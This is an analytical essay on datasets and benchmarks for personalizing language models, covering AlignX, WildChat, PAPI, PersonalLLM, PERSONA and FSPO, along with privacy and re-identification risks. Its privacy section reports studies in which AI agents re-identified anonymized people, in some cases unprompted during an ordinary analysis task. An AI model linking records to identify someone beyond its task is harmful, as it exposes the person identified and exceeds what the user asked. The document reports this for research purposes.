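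Researchers can still use AlignX's assigned preferences to train a model to adjust its answers to a description, and to test whether it does. Random assignment helps because a model can't score well by recognizing which reply most people would like. But AlignX can't show which tastes people have, how often those tastes occur together, or whether someone's past choices predict their next one.

### Why descriptions score 91%

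Li, Guan and colleagues trained two versions of a model called AlignXpert, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and both using a form of DPO. The in-context version receives the persona as part of its prompt. The preference-bridged version receives a short list of preferences instead, such as "Low Agreeableness, Likes parenting", which another model has inferred from the persona. They tested both on 3,716 held-out examples that the same pipeline had produced. These are the accuracies after training on all the data:

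| Information about the user | In-context version | Preference-bridged version |
|---|---|---|
| Four past replies | 59.63% | 57.83% |
| Four past pairs | 58.48% | 59.66% |
| Generated description | 91.44% | 88.46% |
| Combinations of the three | 75.19% | 71.10% |

Qwen wrote each description after reading the two responses that the tested model has to rank and learning which one was preferred, so the description can reveal the answer. For example, if it says that the user likes records and dislikes flippancy, the model can easily rank a response that proposes a spreadsheet above one that is a joke. This suggests a simpler explanation for the results than the conclusion of Li, Guan and colleagues that behaviour is harder to learn from than a description.

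A further test in the paper provides a way to check this. The preference-bridged version received the ground-truth directions, which are computed from the two responses themselves and appear in the last column of our table. It reached 91.36%, and the in-context version reached 91.44% with descriptions alone, so descriptions are about as useful to a model as the ground-truth directions. The two figures come from differently trained models, but the preference-bridged version on its own shows a similar pattern, with 88.46% from descriptions and 91.36% from the ground-truth directions.

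Descriptions probably have an advantage partly because they convey taste more efficiently. Four comments on unrelated threads are a noisy sample of anyone's taste, and a sentence or two about that taste would probably beat them even if the writer had never seen the responses. The preference-bridged version does infer preferences badly from examples, which supports this explanation. Having Qwen write the descriptions from the past replies alone and running the test again would help measure how much of the advantage comes from efficiency.

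*POPI* (2025) comes close to that experiment. It uses AlignX to test a method that infers a user's preferences and puts them into words. The method improved significantly on its base model when it worked from the supplied descriptions or from mixed information, but not when it had only past pairs or past posts. One would expect this result if most of the useful information in AlignX came from the descriptions.

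The past replies used for the lower scores also reveal something about the answer, though much less, because the pipeline chose them for having grades similar to those of the preferred response. The 59.63% accuracy therefore measures how well a model can detect that similarity. With a real person's history, which nobody has selected to fit the test, accuracy could be lower, or higher if people are more consistent than Qwen's grades.

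### What the accuracy figure counts

The accuracy in these tests differs from the pairwise accuracy that most reward-model papers report. Write $\mathcal P$ for the persona, $\pi$ for the tested model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference model, here the original Llama. A preference pair counts as correct if

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, \mathcal P)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x, \mathcal P)} > \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x, \mathcal P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x, \mathcal P)},$$

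where $y_1$ is the preferred response. The tested model only has to lean towards $y_1$ more than Llama does. If Llama considers the rejected response three times as probable and the tested model considers it twice as probable, the pair is correct, although both models favour the wrong response.

This matters for the comparison with untrained models, which score between 47% and 52% on AlignX's test set. Those scores mean that Qwen and Mistral lean towards the preferred response no more than Llama does, though they may still be able to use a persona. When Li, Guan and colleagues gave larger models combined personas and asked which response the user would prefer, Qwen2.5-32B was right in 66.79% of cases, GPT-4 in 63.56% and DeepSeek-R1 in 68.12%. AlignXpert's 75.19% is higher, but it was measured with the more lenient criterion, and AlignXpert was trained on the pipeline's output.

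### More data, lower accuracy on PRISM

Li, Guan and colleagues also tested AlignXpert on other datasets, including PRISM and P-Soups. For PRISM, they gave the model all but one of a participant's preference pairs and had it rank the two responses in the remaining pair. P-Soups contains artificial preferences about expertise, length and friendliness, each tested in both directions. The researchers trained each version of AlignXpert once on a random 7% of AlignX (91,918 examples) and once on all 1,311,622 examples.

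| Test set | In-context, 7% of data | In-context, all data | Preference-bridged, 7% of data | Preference-bridged, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX test set | 70.88% | 75.19% | 64.75% | 71.10% |
| PRISM | 76.69% | 68.17% | 52.43% | 55.86% |
| P-Soups | 76.54% | 63.33% | 76.59% | 81.69% |

With fourteen times as much data, the in-context version scored higher on AlignX and much lower on the other two. The PRISM test has 868 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 8.5-point drop is unlikely to be sampling noise. Li, Guan and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. They consider the preference-bridged version more robust. It improves everywhere in this table, but its 55.86% on PRISM is still well below the 66.86% of an untrained Mistral model. They used the 7% sample for the rest of their experiments.

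The random assignment may have caused the fall on PRISM. Li, Guan and colleagues checked PRISM's pairs by hand and found that most reflect qualities nearly everyone wants, such as friendliness and empathy. In AlignX's Reddit pairs, a response that everyone would like is rejected about as often as it is preferred, so a model trained on a million of them may learn to ignore general quality. This can't explain the result on P-Soups, where no direction is better than its opposite. There the model may have overfitted to the way AlignX's personas are constructed. Whatever the cause, the large corpus did not help the in-context version on PRISM, the only benchmark in the test with real users.

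### Is inference the bottleneck?

The preference-bridged version reached 71.10% with inferred preferences and 91.36% with the ground-truth directions. Li, Guan and colleagues conclude that working out what a user wants is harder than producing a suitable response. An appendix supports the claim that inference is difficult, reporting that only 35.73% of the positive preferences their system inferred, and 41.60% of the negative ones, agreed with the ground truth. The system tended to infer weak preferences where it should have found none.

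The second half of the claim has weaker support. The ground-truth directions describe how two particular responses differ, so the test shows that the model can use an accurate description of that difference. A real user can't provide such a description before the responses exist. The test also has the model rank two finished comments, which doesn't show that it can write a good one.

The same results include a counterexample. On UF-P-4, a test set about four general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, the ground-truth directions told the model exactly which quality to favour but raised accuracy only from 53.09% to 64.00%. Inference may be the main obstacle on AlignX because the 90 dimensions can, by construction, express every preference in that dataset.

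### The authors' defence

Li, Guan and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They describe personas as "inferred proxies" and say they never meant to recover facts about individuals. They also argue, without testing this, that people reveal their preferences in much the same way on Reddit as in conversations with a model.

They argue that using a language model for labelling introduces little bias because the model only labels preferences that the random draw has already fixed. In support, they report that GPT-4 relabelled 100 examples and agreed with 84.78% of Qwen's directions. Four people labelled another 500, and Qwen matched their consensus in 85.07% of cases, while the people agreed with one another in 90.37%. The same four rated the descriptions 8.82 out of 10 on average for qualities such as groundedness, consistency and safety.

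These checks make it likely that Qwen describes the texts correctly, although none of the percentages is corrected for chance agreement, and some judgments are easy to agree on, such as that a comment has nothing to do with camping. The checks don't test whether anybody holds the preferences. High groundedness scores even support the worry about the descriptions, because a description that follows the two responses more faithfully reveals more about the answer. The prompt's own worked example isn't especially faithful. The comment is by someone who can't afford children and is trying to find decent work, but the example describes the person who would prefer it as the founder of a tech startup.

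Stronger support comes from an experiment that reversed the preferences in both the persona and the test pair. On AlignX's own test set, the two versions of AlignXpert changed their ranking to match in 37% and 51% of cases, while untrained models did so in at most 8%. This shows that AlignXpert has learned to respond to personas, but its advantage in human evaluation was much smaller than the accuracies suggest. Annotators judging on the persona's behalf preferred the in-context version's answers in 45.91% of cases and the original Llama's in 37.70%, and called the rest ties.

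AlignX contains little real interaction between users and language models and is primarily a testbed, according to its limitations section. In the preprint, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) wrote more bluntly that the dataset lacked a substantial amount of "real-world data". That wording would mislead readers, because real people wrote the comments and only the users and their preferences are artificial.

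### Chat logs

Logs of conversations with chatbots solve one of AlignX's problems, since they record what people ask a model and how they react to its answers. WildChat is a large public collection of such conversations. It has no accounts or names, but it does include hashed IP addresses. A hash turns an address into a fixed code from which the address can't simply be read off, and conversations with the same code probably come from the same internet connection. (What this means for privacy is a question for later.)

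Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, grouped WildChat's conversations this way and obtained 98,334 users. They kept the 16,573 (about one in six) who wrote in English, had at least three conversations and 15 turns, and showed no sign of automated or malicious use when screened with a language model.

An IP address is a rough substitute for a person. Everyone in a family or an office may share one, and someone who uses a laptop at home and a phone on the train will have at least two. Requiring at least 15 turns of history may make the sharing problem worse, because an address used by five people reaches that minimum sooner than an address used by one. If a user in the data appears to prefer terse answers about code and long ones about poetry, those preferences could come from one person or from two housemates.

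Real users can be less varied than invented ones. Zhang, Liu and August had a model list each user's attributes, then measured how much the lists differed. Unfiltered WildChat scored 0.656, below two of the three synthetic datasets they compared it with, partly because so many of its users only ask about code. A group of 5,000 WildChat users sampled for diversity scored 0.737, higher than all three. This shows that WildChat contains varied users, but it is only weak evidence of how varied its typical users are.

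The larger gap is that WildChat records no choices. A user saw one answer and carried on, complained or left. A complaint suggests that something was wrong with the answer, but silence could mean that the user was satisfied, lost interest or was interrupted. To get preference pairs from these histories, a builder has to generate a second response and have someone decide which one the user would have preferred. The user isn't available, so an outsider or a model has to decide, and the preference is again assigned. Zhang, Liu and August paid annotators to check the inferred attributes, which were often wrong, and to judge the personalized responses. They write that ideally the users themselves would judge the responses.

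Some logs do contain choices. On the Arena website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *EpiPersona* (2026) names Arena and PRISM among the few public datasets with several preference records per user. Such a log offers what AlignX and WildChat each lack, but only for visitors who return often enough to leave a history.

### Personality questionnaires

The link between data and person is much more secure in PAPI, a dataset of answers to personality tests. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, built it from the answers of 307,313 volunteers who completed an online questionnaire between 1998 and 2019. The volunteers' average age was 25, and 60% were women. They were anonymous, but each record contains one person's answers to hundreds of questions.

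Each question gives a statement about behaviour and asks how accurately it describes the respondent, on a five-point scale. A model learns a person's answers to a version with 120 questions and then has to answer a version with 300 as that person would. For each of the Big Five traits, the score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \left| a_{\text{model}}(q) - a_{\text{person}}(q) \right|,$$

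where $a(q)$ is the answer to question $q$ as a number from 1 to 5, and $N$ is the number of questions about that trait. Zhu and colleagues average this over the test subjects. Zero is a perfect match. They give 5 as the worst possible score, but answers between 1 and 5 can't be more than 4 apart.

The 300-question version includes all 120 questions from the shorter one. Unless an evaluator removes them, the model has already been given their answers, and a low score will partly reflect recall of those answers. Zhu and colleagues also selected the test subjects in an unusual way, sorting everybody into 300 clusters and taking the person nearest the centre of each. This favours people who resemble many others over those with odd combinations of traits.

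PAPI contains answers from real people, but no prompts to a model, model responses or choices between responses. All the answers predate ChatGPT. A model that does well on PAPI can imitate how a person describes themselves, and Zhu and colleagues treat this as alignment with the person's preferences. AlignX makes the same inference when it derives a reader's tastes from a writer's apparent traits. The inference may hold for some traits, since talkative people may enjoy a talkative assistant, but it looks doubtful for others. Someone who agrees that they panic easily is unlikely to want responses that sound panicked when they ask a model for medical advice.

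A team could find out by giving the questionnaire to people who also compare responses, then checking whether their answers predict their choices. The nearest existing evidence is discouraging, since survey answers in PRISM and *LiteraryTaste* were poor predictors of the same people's later choices.

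## Generating simulated users and machine-made labels

AlignX and PAPI infer preferences from what people wrote or ticked for other purposes. A dataset builder can instead invent the users and decide what they prefer. The users' choices between responses can then come from a formula that scores any response for each user, or from a language model that reads a description of a person and chooses as that person would.

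### Users made from a formula

*PersonalLLM* builds its simulated users from ten existing reward models, which differ in which of several good responses they score highest. Each user has its own set of weights for the ten models. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the models' scores, the same form of reward as in reward factorization.

Suppose there were only three reward models, which score response A at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 and response B at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. A user who weights the models 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 prefers A, which scores 0.63 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.75 against 0.46 for B. A user with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 prefers B, which scores 0.70 against 0.33 for A. The third model scores both responses the same, so its weight doesn't affect which one a user prefers. Users prefer A whenever their first weight is more than 1.2 times their second.

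The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. When $\alpha$ is large, every user gives each model about a tenth of the weight, so all users agree. When it is very small, each user puts almost all the weight on one model. *PersonalLLM* uses $\alpha = 0.05$ in its experiments, at which a user's largest weight averages at least 0.70 (calculated from the distribution's formula). A typical user's preferences therefore mostly follow one of the ten reward models, and a thousand such users have far fewer than a thousand distinct tastes.

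For each of 10,402 prompts, these users choose among eight responses written by strong models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In populations of 1,000 users, the most popular response won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When the same team instead prompted a reward model to score the responses for each of 1,000 written personas, the most popular response won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. This result may understate how much preferences can vary between personas, since a reward model trained to score general quality might largely ignore a description of the user.

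The simulated users can be varied without being realistic. When they answered opinion-poll questions, the spread of their answers scored 0.839 out of 1 for similarity to the US population's. But ada, an early and very small OpenAI model, scored almost as well for Americans earning under $30,000, with 0.833 against 0.838 for the simulated users. The measure also compares only totals, so it can't show whether any one user's combination of answers resembles a real person's.

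*PersonalLLM* does not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. It compares itself to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which progress carried over to practical uses, even though few people need a computer to distinguish 120 breeds of dog. The comparison is limited because *PersonalLLM* uses simulated users, whereas ImageNet used photographs of real objects.

### Users made from a description

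The alternative is persona prompting, in which a language model reads a description of a person and judges responses in that role. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an invented population that resembles the US census, and *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 50 famous people. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to create Roleplay, a dataset for training a personalized model.

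| | PERSONA | WikiPersona | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,586 invented Americans | 50 famous people | 1,500 invented people from several continents |
| Source of the profile | Census survey records and personality statistics, with details added by GPT-4 | What GPT-4 knows about the person | Age, region and gender, with details added by GPT-4o |
| Questions | 3,868 controversial prompts from PRISM | For each person, 100 of their own and 100 shared with contrasting people | Some for everybody, some for people with a particular trait |
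| Responses | A generic answer by GPT-4 and GPT-4's rewrite of it for the persona | Four varied answers by a small model, Zephyr, without information about the user | Answers by several models, each following a different viewpoint |
| What decides the label | The rewrite always counts as preferred | GPT-4 in the person's role | GPT-4o in the persona's role |
| Preference pairs | 317,200 | 10,000 | About 420,000 |

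Castricato and colleagues paired personas with prompts at random, which removes the link between a person and their topics that complicates PRISM. But each labelled pair contains a generic answer and a rewrite tailored to the persona, so a model could score highly by always picking the answer that looks tailored, while ignoring the persona. Pairing rewrites for two different personas would prevent this. GPT-4, playing the persona, preferred the rewrite 96% of the time, but it had also written both answers.

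They also recruited 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas and answer ten questions each. Agreement between GPT-4 and these people mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. This shows that people and models draw similar inferences from a description. If both infer that retired farmers dislike jargon, their answers will agree even if real retired farmers don't mind it.

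WikiPersona avoids the giveaway in PERSONA's pairs. Tang and colleagues used Zephyr to generate 50 answers to each question, leaving out of the prompt who was asking. They kept four that differed in content but were rated about equally by a general reward model. On questions shared across personas, the same answer can be preferred for one person and rejected for another. Human annotators agreed with 78% of GPT-4's preference labels, though none of the 50 celebrities took part. Tang and colleagues claim only that each persona should be consistent, not that a model can represent these people faithfully.

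### How much does a description settle?

A short persona description leaves most preferences open, and Singh and colleagues had to deal with this when building theirs. One of their personas began as a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. She asks how to start a career in digital marketing, and the two answers suggest freelancing for small businesses or building a website of her own. Her description doesn't determine which she would prefer. In such cases, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a sentence to the description that would lead a later judge to the same choice. Here, it added that she prefers hands-on experience and connecting with local communities.

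After many rounds of this, GPT-4o relabels all the persona's pairs using the finished description. Singh and colleagues show it each pair in both orders and discard any pair where the order changes its choice.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o label the same pairs ten times and calculated the entropy of its choices. Entropy is zero when the choice is always the same and 0.69 nats when each option is chosen equally often. It fell from 0.64 nats with the original descriptions to 0.13 with the finished ones. If every pair had the same split, those values would correspond to splits of about 66 to 34 and 97 to 3. So GPT-4o could infer very little about what the person would choose from age, region, gender and a hobby or two, and many of the preferences in Roleplay must have started as random draws.

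Singh and colleagues argue that the random draws let personas depart from the model's stereotypes. But a persona's tastes may not fit together as a real person's do. One finished persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures, values long-term financial security, is interested in living in a van, prefers traditional learning methods and worries about fast food. A real person could fit this description, but the combination depends on what GPT-4o happened to add, so it doesn't show which tastes tend to occur together.

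The responses also lacked variety. Ten answers from Llama 3.2 3B to the same question had an average similarity of 0.96 at a low temperature and 0.94 at a high one, where 1 means identical in meaning. The average fell to 0.78 when a model first listed several viewpoints and then wrote one answer for each, and to 0.71 when the builders also used several models. They also regenerated data when simulated users disagreed with one another too much. The amount of disagreement in Roleplay is therefore partly a design decision and is not an estimate of how much people differ.

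### What simulation is good for

A simulated user has preferences that the researcher can look up. Singh and colleagues train a model to read a simulated user's past choices and write a description of the user, and they reward it for coming close to the true description. They couldn't compute this reward for a real person, because there is no true description to compare against.

Simulated users can also label as many responses as an experiment needs. In one experiment, *PersonalLLM* gives each new user a database of 10,000 earlier users with 50 prompts each, and finds a small benefit from borrowing examples from similar users. Paying participants for those 500,000 records at PRISM's rate per exchange would cost about £290,000. Castricato and colleagues point out that simulated users can score any new response, including those from newly trained models, which PRISM's participants can't come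 back to judge, and that every research team can consult the same simulated users.

Simulated users make it cheap to run control experiments that would be hard to justify with paid participants. *PersonalLLM* gave Llama-3-8B up to five examples of what a user liked before it answered a new prompt. In one condition, the examples were the user's least favourite responses, falsely labelled as favourites. Llama's answers still scored higher with the user than they did without any examples, probably because stronger models had written all the examples and seeing them improved Llama's writing. Some of the apparent personalization in such an experiment is therefore a general improvement in quality.

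Datasets of simulated users also contain little personal data to protect, although PERSONA starts from the anonymized survey records of real Americans, and WikiPersona assigns opinions to named people, many of whom are alive.

### Testing synthetic training on real people

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains a model to adapt to a user from a handful of their choices. Each training example contains several pairs of answers with one simulated user's choice from each, followed by a new question and two answers. The model learns to give a higher probability to the answer this user preferred. After training on many users, it should be able to adapt to a new one. In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers.

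Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B in this way on Roleplay and then recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each person first chose between two answers to each of nine questions. They then compared answers to 11 new questions, choosing each time between one from FSPO and one from another model. The team kept the answers similar in length, layout and number of viewpoints. People chose FSPO's answer in 68.2% of comparisons with the original Llama, and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset.

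The human study is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce answers real people like better. It is weaker evidence that the nine choices were responsible, because it did not include a pooled model. In tests with simulated users, a pooled model beat the original Llama 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. A stronger control than a pooled model would be to give FSPO another participant's nine choices and see whether people still preferred its answers.

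The questions were also about everyday choices, such as what to do at the weekend or which podcast to try. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values, and they call the study preliminary.

The FSPO paper reports in a one-paragraph appendix that FSPO also predicted the choices of real people in PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. Lee and colleagues found a gain of only 1.7 points on PRISM with their personalized method. It is unclear why FSPO's gain is so much larger, because the appendix doesn't explain how the team formed the pairs or chose each user's examples.

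### The circularity objection

A method can do well on simulated users by recovering the rule that generated them. In FSPO's synthetic tests, GPT-4o plays the persona to label the training pairs, and later scores the trained model's answers in the same way. With the description step, FSPO won 90.3% of these comparisons, almost as many as a model that received the true persona (90.9%). It has learned which answers GPT-4o would choose for such a persona. Singh and colleagues once mistakenly call these 1,500 simulated users "real users". With real people, FSPO's win rate over the original Llama was 14 points lower than the 82.6% it reached on simulated users without the description step.

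The same problem can arise without a language model as judge. Reward factorization assumes that users' rewards take a particular form, and *PersonalLLM* gives its simulated users rewards of exactly that form. The assumption is therefore correct for these users, but what form real people's preferences take is an open question. This may partly explain why the factorization method of Lee and colleagues gained more over the pooled model on *PersonalLLM* than on PRISM, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

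Simulated users are useful for finding faults in a method because the rule behind their choices is known. If an algorithm can't recover the taste of a user who follows a simple formula without error, there is little reason to trust it with people. Simulation doesn't help to determine which of two working methods real users would prefer, because the ranking may depend on which method's assumptions the generator shares. Whether the ranking holds for real users depends on how closely simulated users resemble them, which several teams measured in 2026.

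### Synthetic survey respondents

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, the models received the demographic details of about 100 respondents and predicted their answers.

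The study is most useful for comparing language models with simpler predictors that don't use one. The simplest is a table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best language models only matched this table, and a statistical model trained on the same facts did better. On the World Values Survey, all four language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

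The models also exaggerated how much groups differ. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence real Americans have in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to about 67%. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. If such a model labelled a preference dataset, a personalized model could score well on it by guessing people's tastes from their politics, but would misjudge most real users.

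Chen and colleagues limit their claim to models that receive only demographic facts. PERSONA and Roleplay add values, habits and tastes, and choosing between two chatbot answers differs from answering a survey. But *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 20 sources of human data and found that richer profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others. Most of the team work for a synthetic research company, so they had little to gain from this result.

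They also found that models often answer too consistently. People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, so a simulation that never does misrepresents them. Roleplay goes further, because its builders rewrote descriptions and discarded pairs to make the labels consistent. This makes the users easier to learn from, but a model trained on them gets few examples of people who contradict themselves.

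### Judges in the user's role

Persona prompting also assumes that a model can judge whether a response suits a given user. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting writing style, tests this by having gpt-oss-120b judge responses from models that had no information about the user. The judge still scored the larger of two Qwen models 16 to 30 percent higher for personalization than the smaller one, so it was partly scoring general quality. Scores also rose when a model was told to write as if it knew the user well. Giving the judge a profile or persona reduced both effects but did not remove them.

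Zhang, Liu and August compared LLM judges with human annotators. The annotators rated personalized responses against generic ones and found 54.6% of the personalized ones no better. Every LLM judge gave higher ratings than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The annotators were judging on behalf of WildChat users they had never met, so the study doesn't show whether their ratings or the models' are closer to what the users would have given.

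Systematic errors in labels matter more than random ones, which partly cancel out over many pairs. If a judge consistently favours responses that sound personal, a model trained on its labels will learn to sound personal to everyone.

### Better simulators and human calibration

Defenders of simulation can answer that these are faults of particular simulators, and that human data can correct them. *PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from real people's answers to an international values survey. In a test on India, this data aligned models with Indian values more effectively than data made in the same way from purely synthetic personas. The synthetic set had only about 5,500 preference rows, far fewer than *PLURAL*, so its size may explain some of the difference.

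*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates one particular person by showing a language model that person's earlier judgements, the reasons they gave, and records of how they used the interface. The model first predicts whether the person would have a preference between two new responses and, if so, which one they would choose. Allowing for no preference is a sensible addition, because labelling rules such as PERSONA's give every persona a preference on every pair.

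Researchers can also test this kind of simulator by holding back some of the person's judgements and seeing whether it predicts them. Chidichimo and colleagues describe a suitable benchmark from earlier work by Park and colleagues, who simulated people from interviews and compared the simulation's accuracy with how well the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A simulator that matches a person's answers about as often as the person reproduces them is as accurate as can reasonably be expected, at least on the kinds of question tested.

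Calibration removes some of simulation's advantages. The builder again has to collect judgements from real people, though perhaps only a few dozen from each. A simulator that can predict a particular person's choices also contains information about that person, which the builder must protect like any other personal data.

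## Privacy, consent and the terms of release

Information that helps a model predict a person's choices can also help a stranger identify that person. Suppose a preference dataset includes three conversations from user 0417. She asks how to sleep between night shifts on a hospital ward, how to train for a hill race, and how to word a eulogy for her brother. Thousands of people might have written any one of these, but perhaps only one wrote all three. Removing the user ID would break the link between the conversations, but a model could then no longer learn from them that she likes short, plain answers.

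Seven facts, each true of one person in ten and unrelated to the others, would narrow the UK's 69 million people to about seven. Facts about real people are often related, so each one narrows the field less. For example, hospital staff are more likely than others to work nights. But a long chat history contains far more than seven facts.

A direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or an account number, identifies a person by itself. Pseudonymous records replace it with a code, such as 0417, and whoever holds the key can match the code to a name. An inferred attribute is something a reader works out about that person, for example that 0417 is a nurse in her thirties. Re-identification means finding out who 0417 is. Inference can do harm even without re-identification, since a company can guess at someone's health and target advertisements to them without knowing their name.

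### What a chat history gives away

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to check all 1,242,109 messages for personal information, and it flagged 34.5% of them. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% the user's state of mind. Explicit statements of age made up 1.5%, and explicit statements of gender made up 0.3%.

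The researchers then discarded the flagged messages and had the same model infer the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

| Group | Users | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
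| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model's errors followed stereotypes. In its written reasons, it treated technical questions as evidence of being male, technical skill as evidence of being Western, and contemporary interests as evidence of being young. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain.

The overall figures are less alarming than they first appear. The model got gender right for about 76% of users, but guessing "man" every time would have scored 66%. For age, its F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false identifications and is at best 1) was 0.51, barely above the 0.48 of a much simpler classifier. Country was the clearest success, at 0.86 against 0.52, but Brazilians are easy to identify because they write in Portuguese. Place names may also have helped, since software removed them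 before the test according to the paper's introduction, but only counted them according to its method section.

For both gender and country, half of the model's correct identifications required no more than the first 5% of the user's history. For a donor with an average history, that is about fifty messages. Most PRISM participants wrote fewer, but a Community Alignment annotator might have produced at least that many.

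### From a history to a name

Identifying someone takes much more than knowing their probable age and country. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who has a user's earlier conversations can recognize that user's new, anonymous ones. Their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, draws on WildChat and on SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents. They treated the most recent quarter of each dataset as anonymous and looked for the most similar earlier conversations.

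The threshold for a match was set so that at most 10% of users with no records on file were wrongly matched to someone. At that threshold, the matching methods linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of about 30 SWE-Chat users and for up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5% of the SWE-Chat users and 1% of the WildChat users.

The SWE-Chat figure comes from very few people, and programmers often return to the same project. In WildChat, if users with and without earlier conversations were equally common, at least half of the method's matches would be false. But one person in WildChat may appear under several codes, which makes the measured recognition rate lower than the true rate.

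An outsider without such a file would have to gather clues elsewhere, and two older cases show that this is possible. In 2006 AOL published search histories under numeric codes, and journalists soon traced one to a named woman. Netflix published coded film ratings the same year, and two computer scientists showed that a handful of ratings could pick out a subscriber. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both re-identifications with AI agents. In the Netflix test, the agent received two of a person's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 subscribers. GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. The original hand-built method reached 56.0% in one setting and 60.2% in another. With eight ratings, both models exceeded 97%.

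Film ratings are the closest analogue to linked preference judgements because they record only what somebody liked and contain no text. But the re-identification test guaranteed that the person was in the dataset, and it supplied the outside evidence needed to identify them. In practice, such evidence exists for films because people post reviews under their own names. Hardly anyone posts ratings of chatbot answers, so the text in a preference dataset is probably a greater privacy risk than the choices.

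Ko and colleagues also built InferLink, a benchmark in which an agent works with two tables, one anonymous and one with identities, that have one person in common. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match without naming anybody, the rates rose to 92% and 85%. Each table has only ten rows and contains deliberately distinctive clues, so the benchmark measures how readily an agent links the two records more than how hard they are to link. An instruction to protect privacy cut accidental identification to 7% or less, but the models' success at the ordinary task fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

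Identification was rarer with real text and no prepared list of candidates. Ko and colleagues chose 40 AOL histories that were rich in clues, and an agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the team could confirm. From 30 redacted ChatGPT conversations, it named one person, who belonged to a group of at most twelve possible users. The researchers acknowledge that these counts can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would be identified, because of how the cases were selected.

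### What each protection costs

Every careful dataset builder removes names and contact details, which does almost no harm to personalization. But this leaves the clues that the agents used to recognize users. Pham and colleagues therefore tried two stronger methods. One rewrote every prompt in a formal register, and the other replaced identifying details with placeholders and standardized emoji, unusual capitalization and pet phrases. Neither reduced recognition by much, partly because a single recognizable conversation is enough to identify a user.

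Rewriting prompts also makes the data less accurate, because each person's choice is then recorded against a prompt they never wrote. Someone who types "idk just tell me" may want a different answer from someone who writes three careful paragraphs, and a formal rewrite removes the difference in how they wrote.

Coarsening a profile means replacing an exact age with a bracket or a town with a region. This probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since demographic facts and survey answers have been poor predictors of people's choices in the datasets described so far. But coarsening makes it harder to check whether a model serves a small group badly. It also protects privacy less than it seems to if a model can infer the missing details from conversations in the same file.

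Removing the user identifier reduces a dataset's usefulness the most, because it removes the only evidence that one person's tastes are steady. Kumar and colleagues accepted that loss when they built ComPRed around communities, partly to avoid the privacy concerns of individual feedback and partly because academics can't easily collect enough of it. AlignX has no real identifiers either. Even without identifiers, records from the same person can sometimes be linked. Pham and colleagues grouped anonymous conversations by similarity, without any earlier records of their authors. Their method scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means a perfect grouping by author, while simple baselines scored 0.1 to 0.3. This is too unreliable for learning anybody's tastes, but someone looking for a particular person may need only one correct link.

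As a compromise, a builder could keep the identifier that links each person's choices on assigned prompts, but remove it from the conversations they wrote themselves. Part of Community Alignment uses assigned prompts, and the choices there reflect annotators' taste without containing anything they wrote. Nineteen choices between two responses allow 524,288 combinations, so most people's patterns would be unique, but a pattern could identify someone only if a second copy existed with their name on it. Without a link to the self-written conversations, researchers could not study how a person's taste carries over to the questions they care about.

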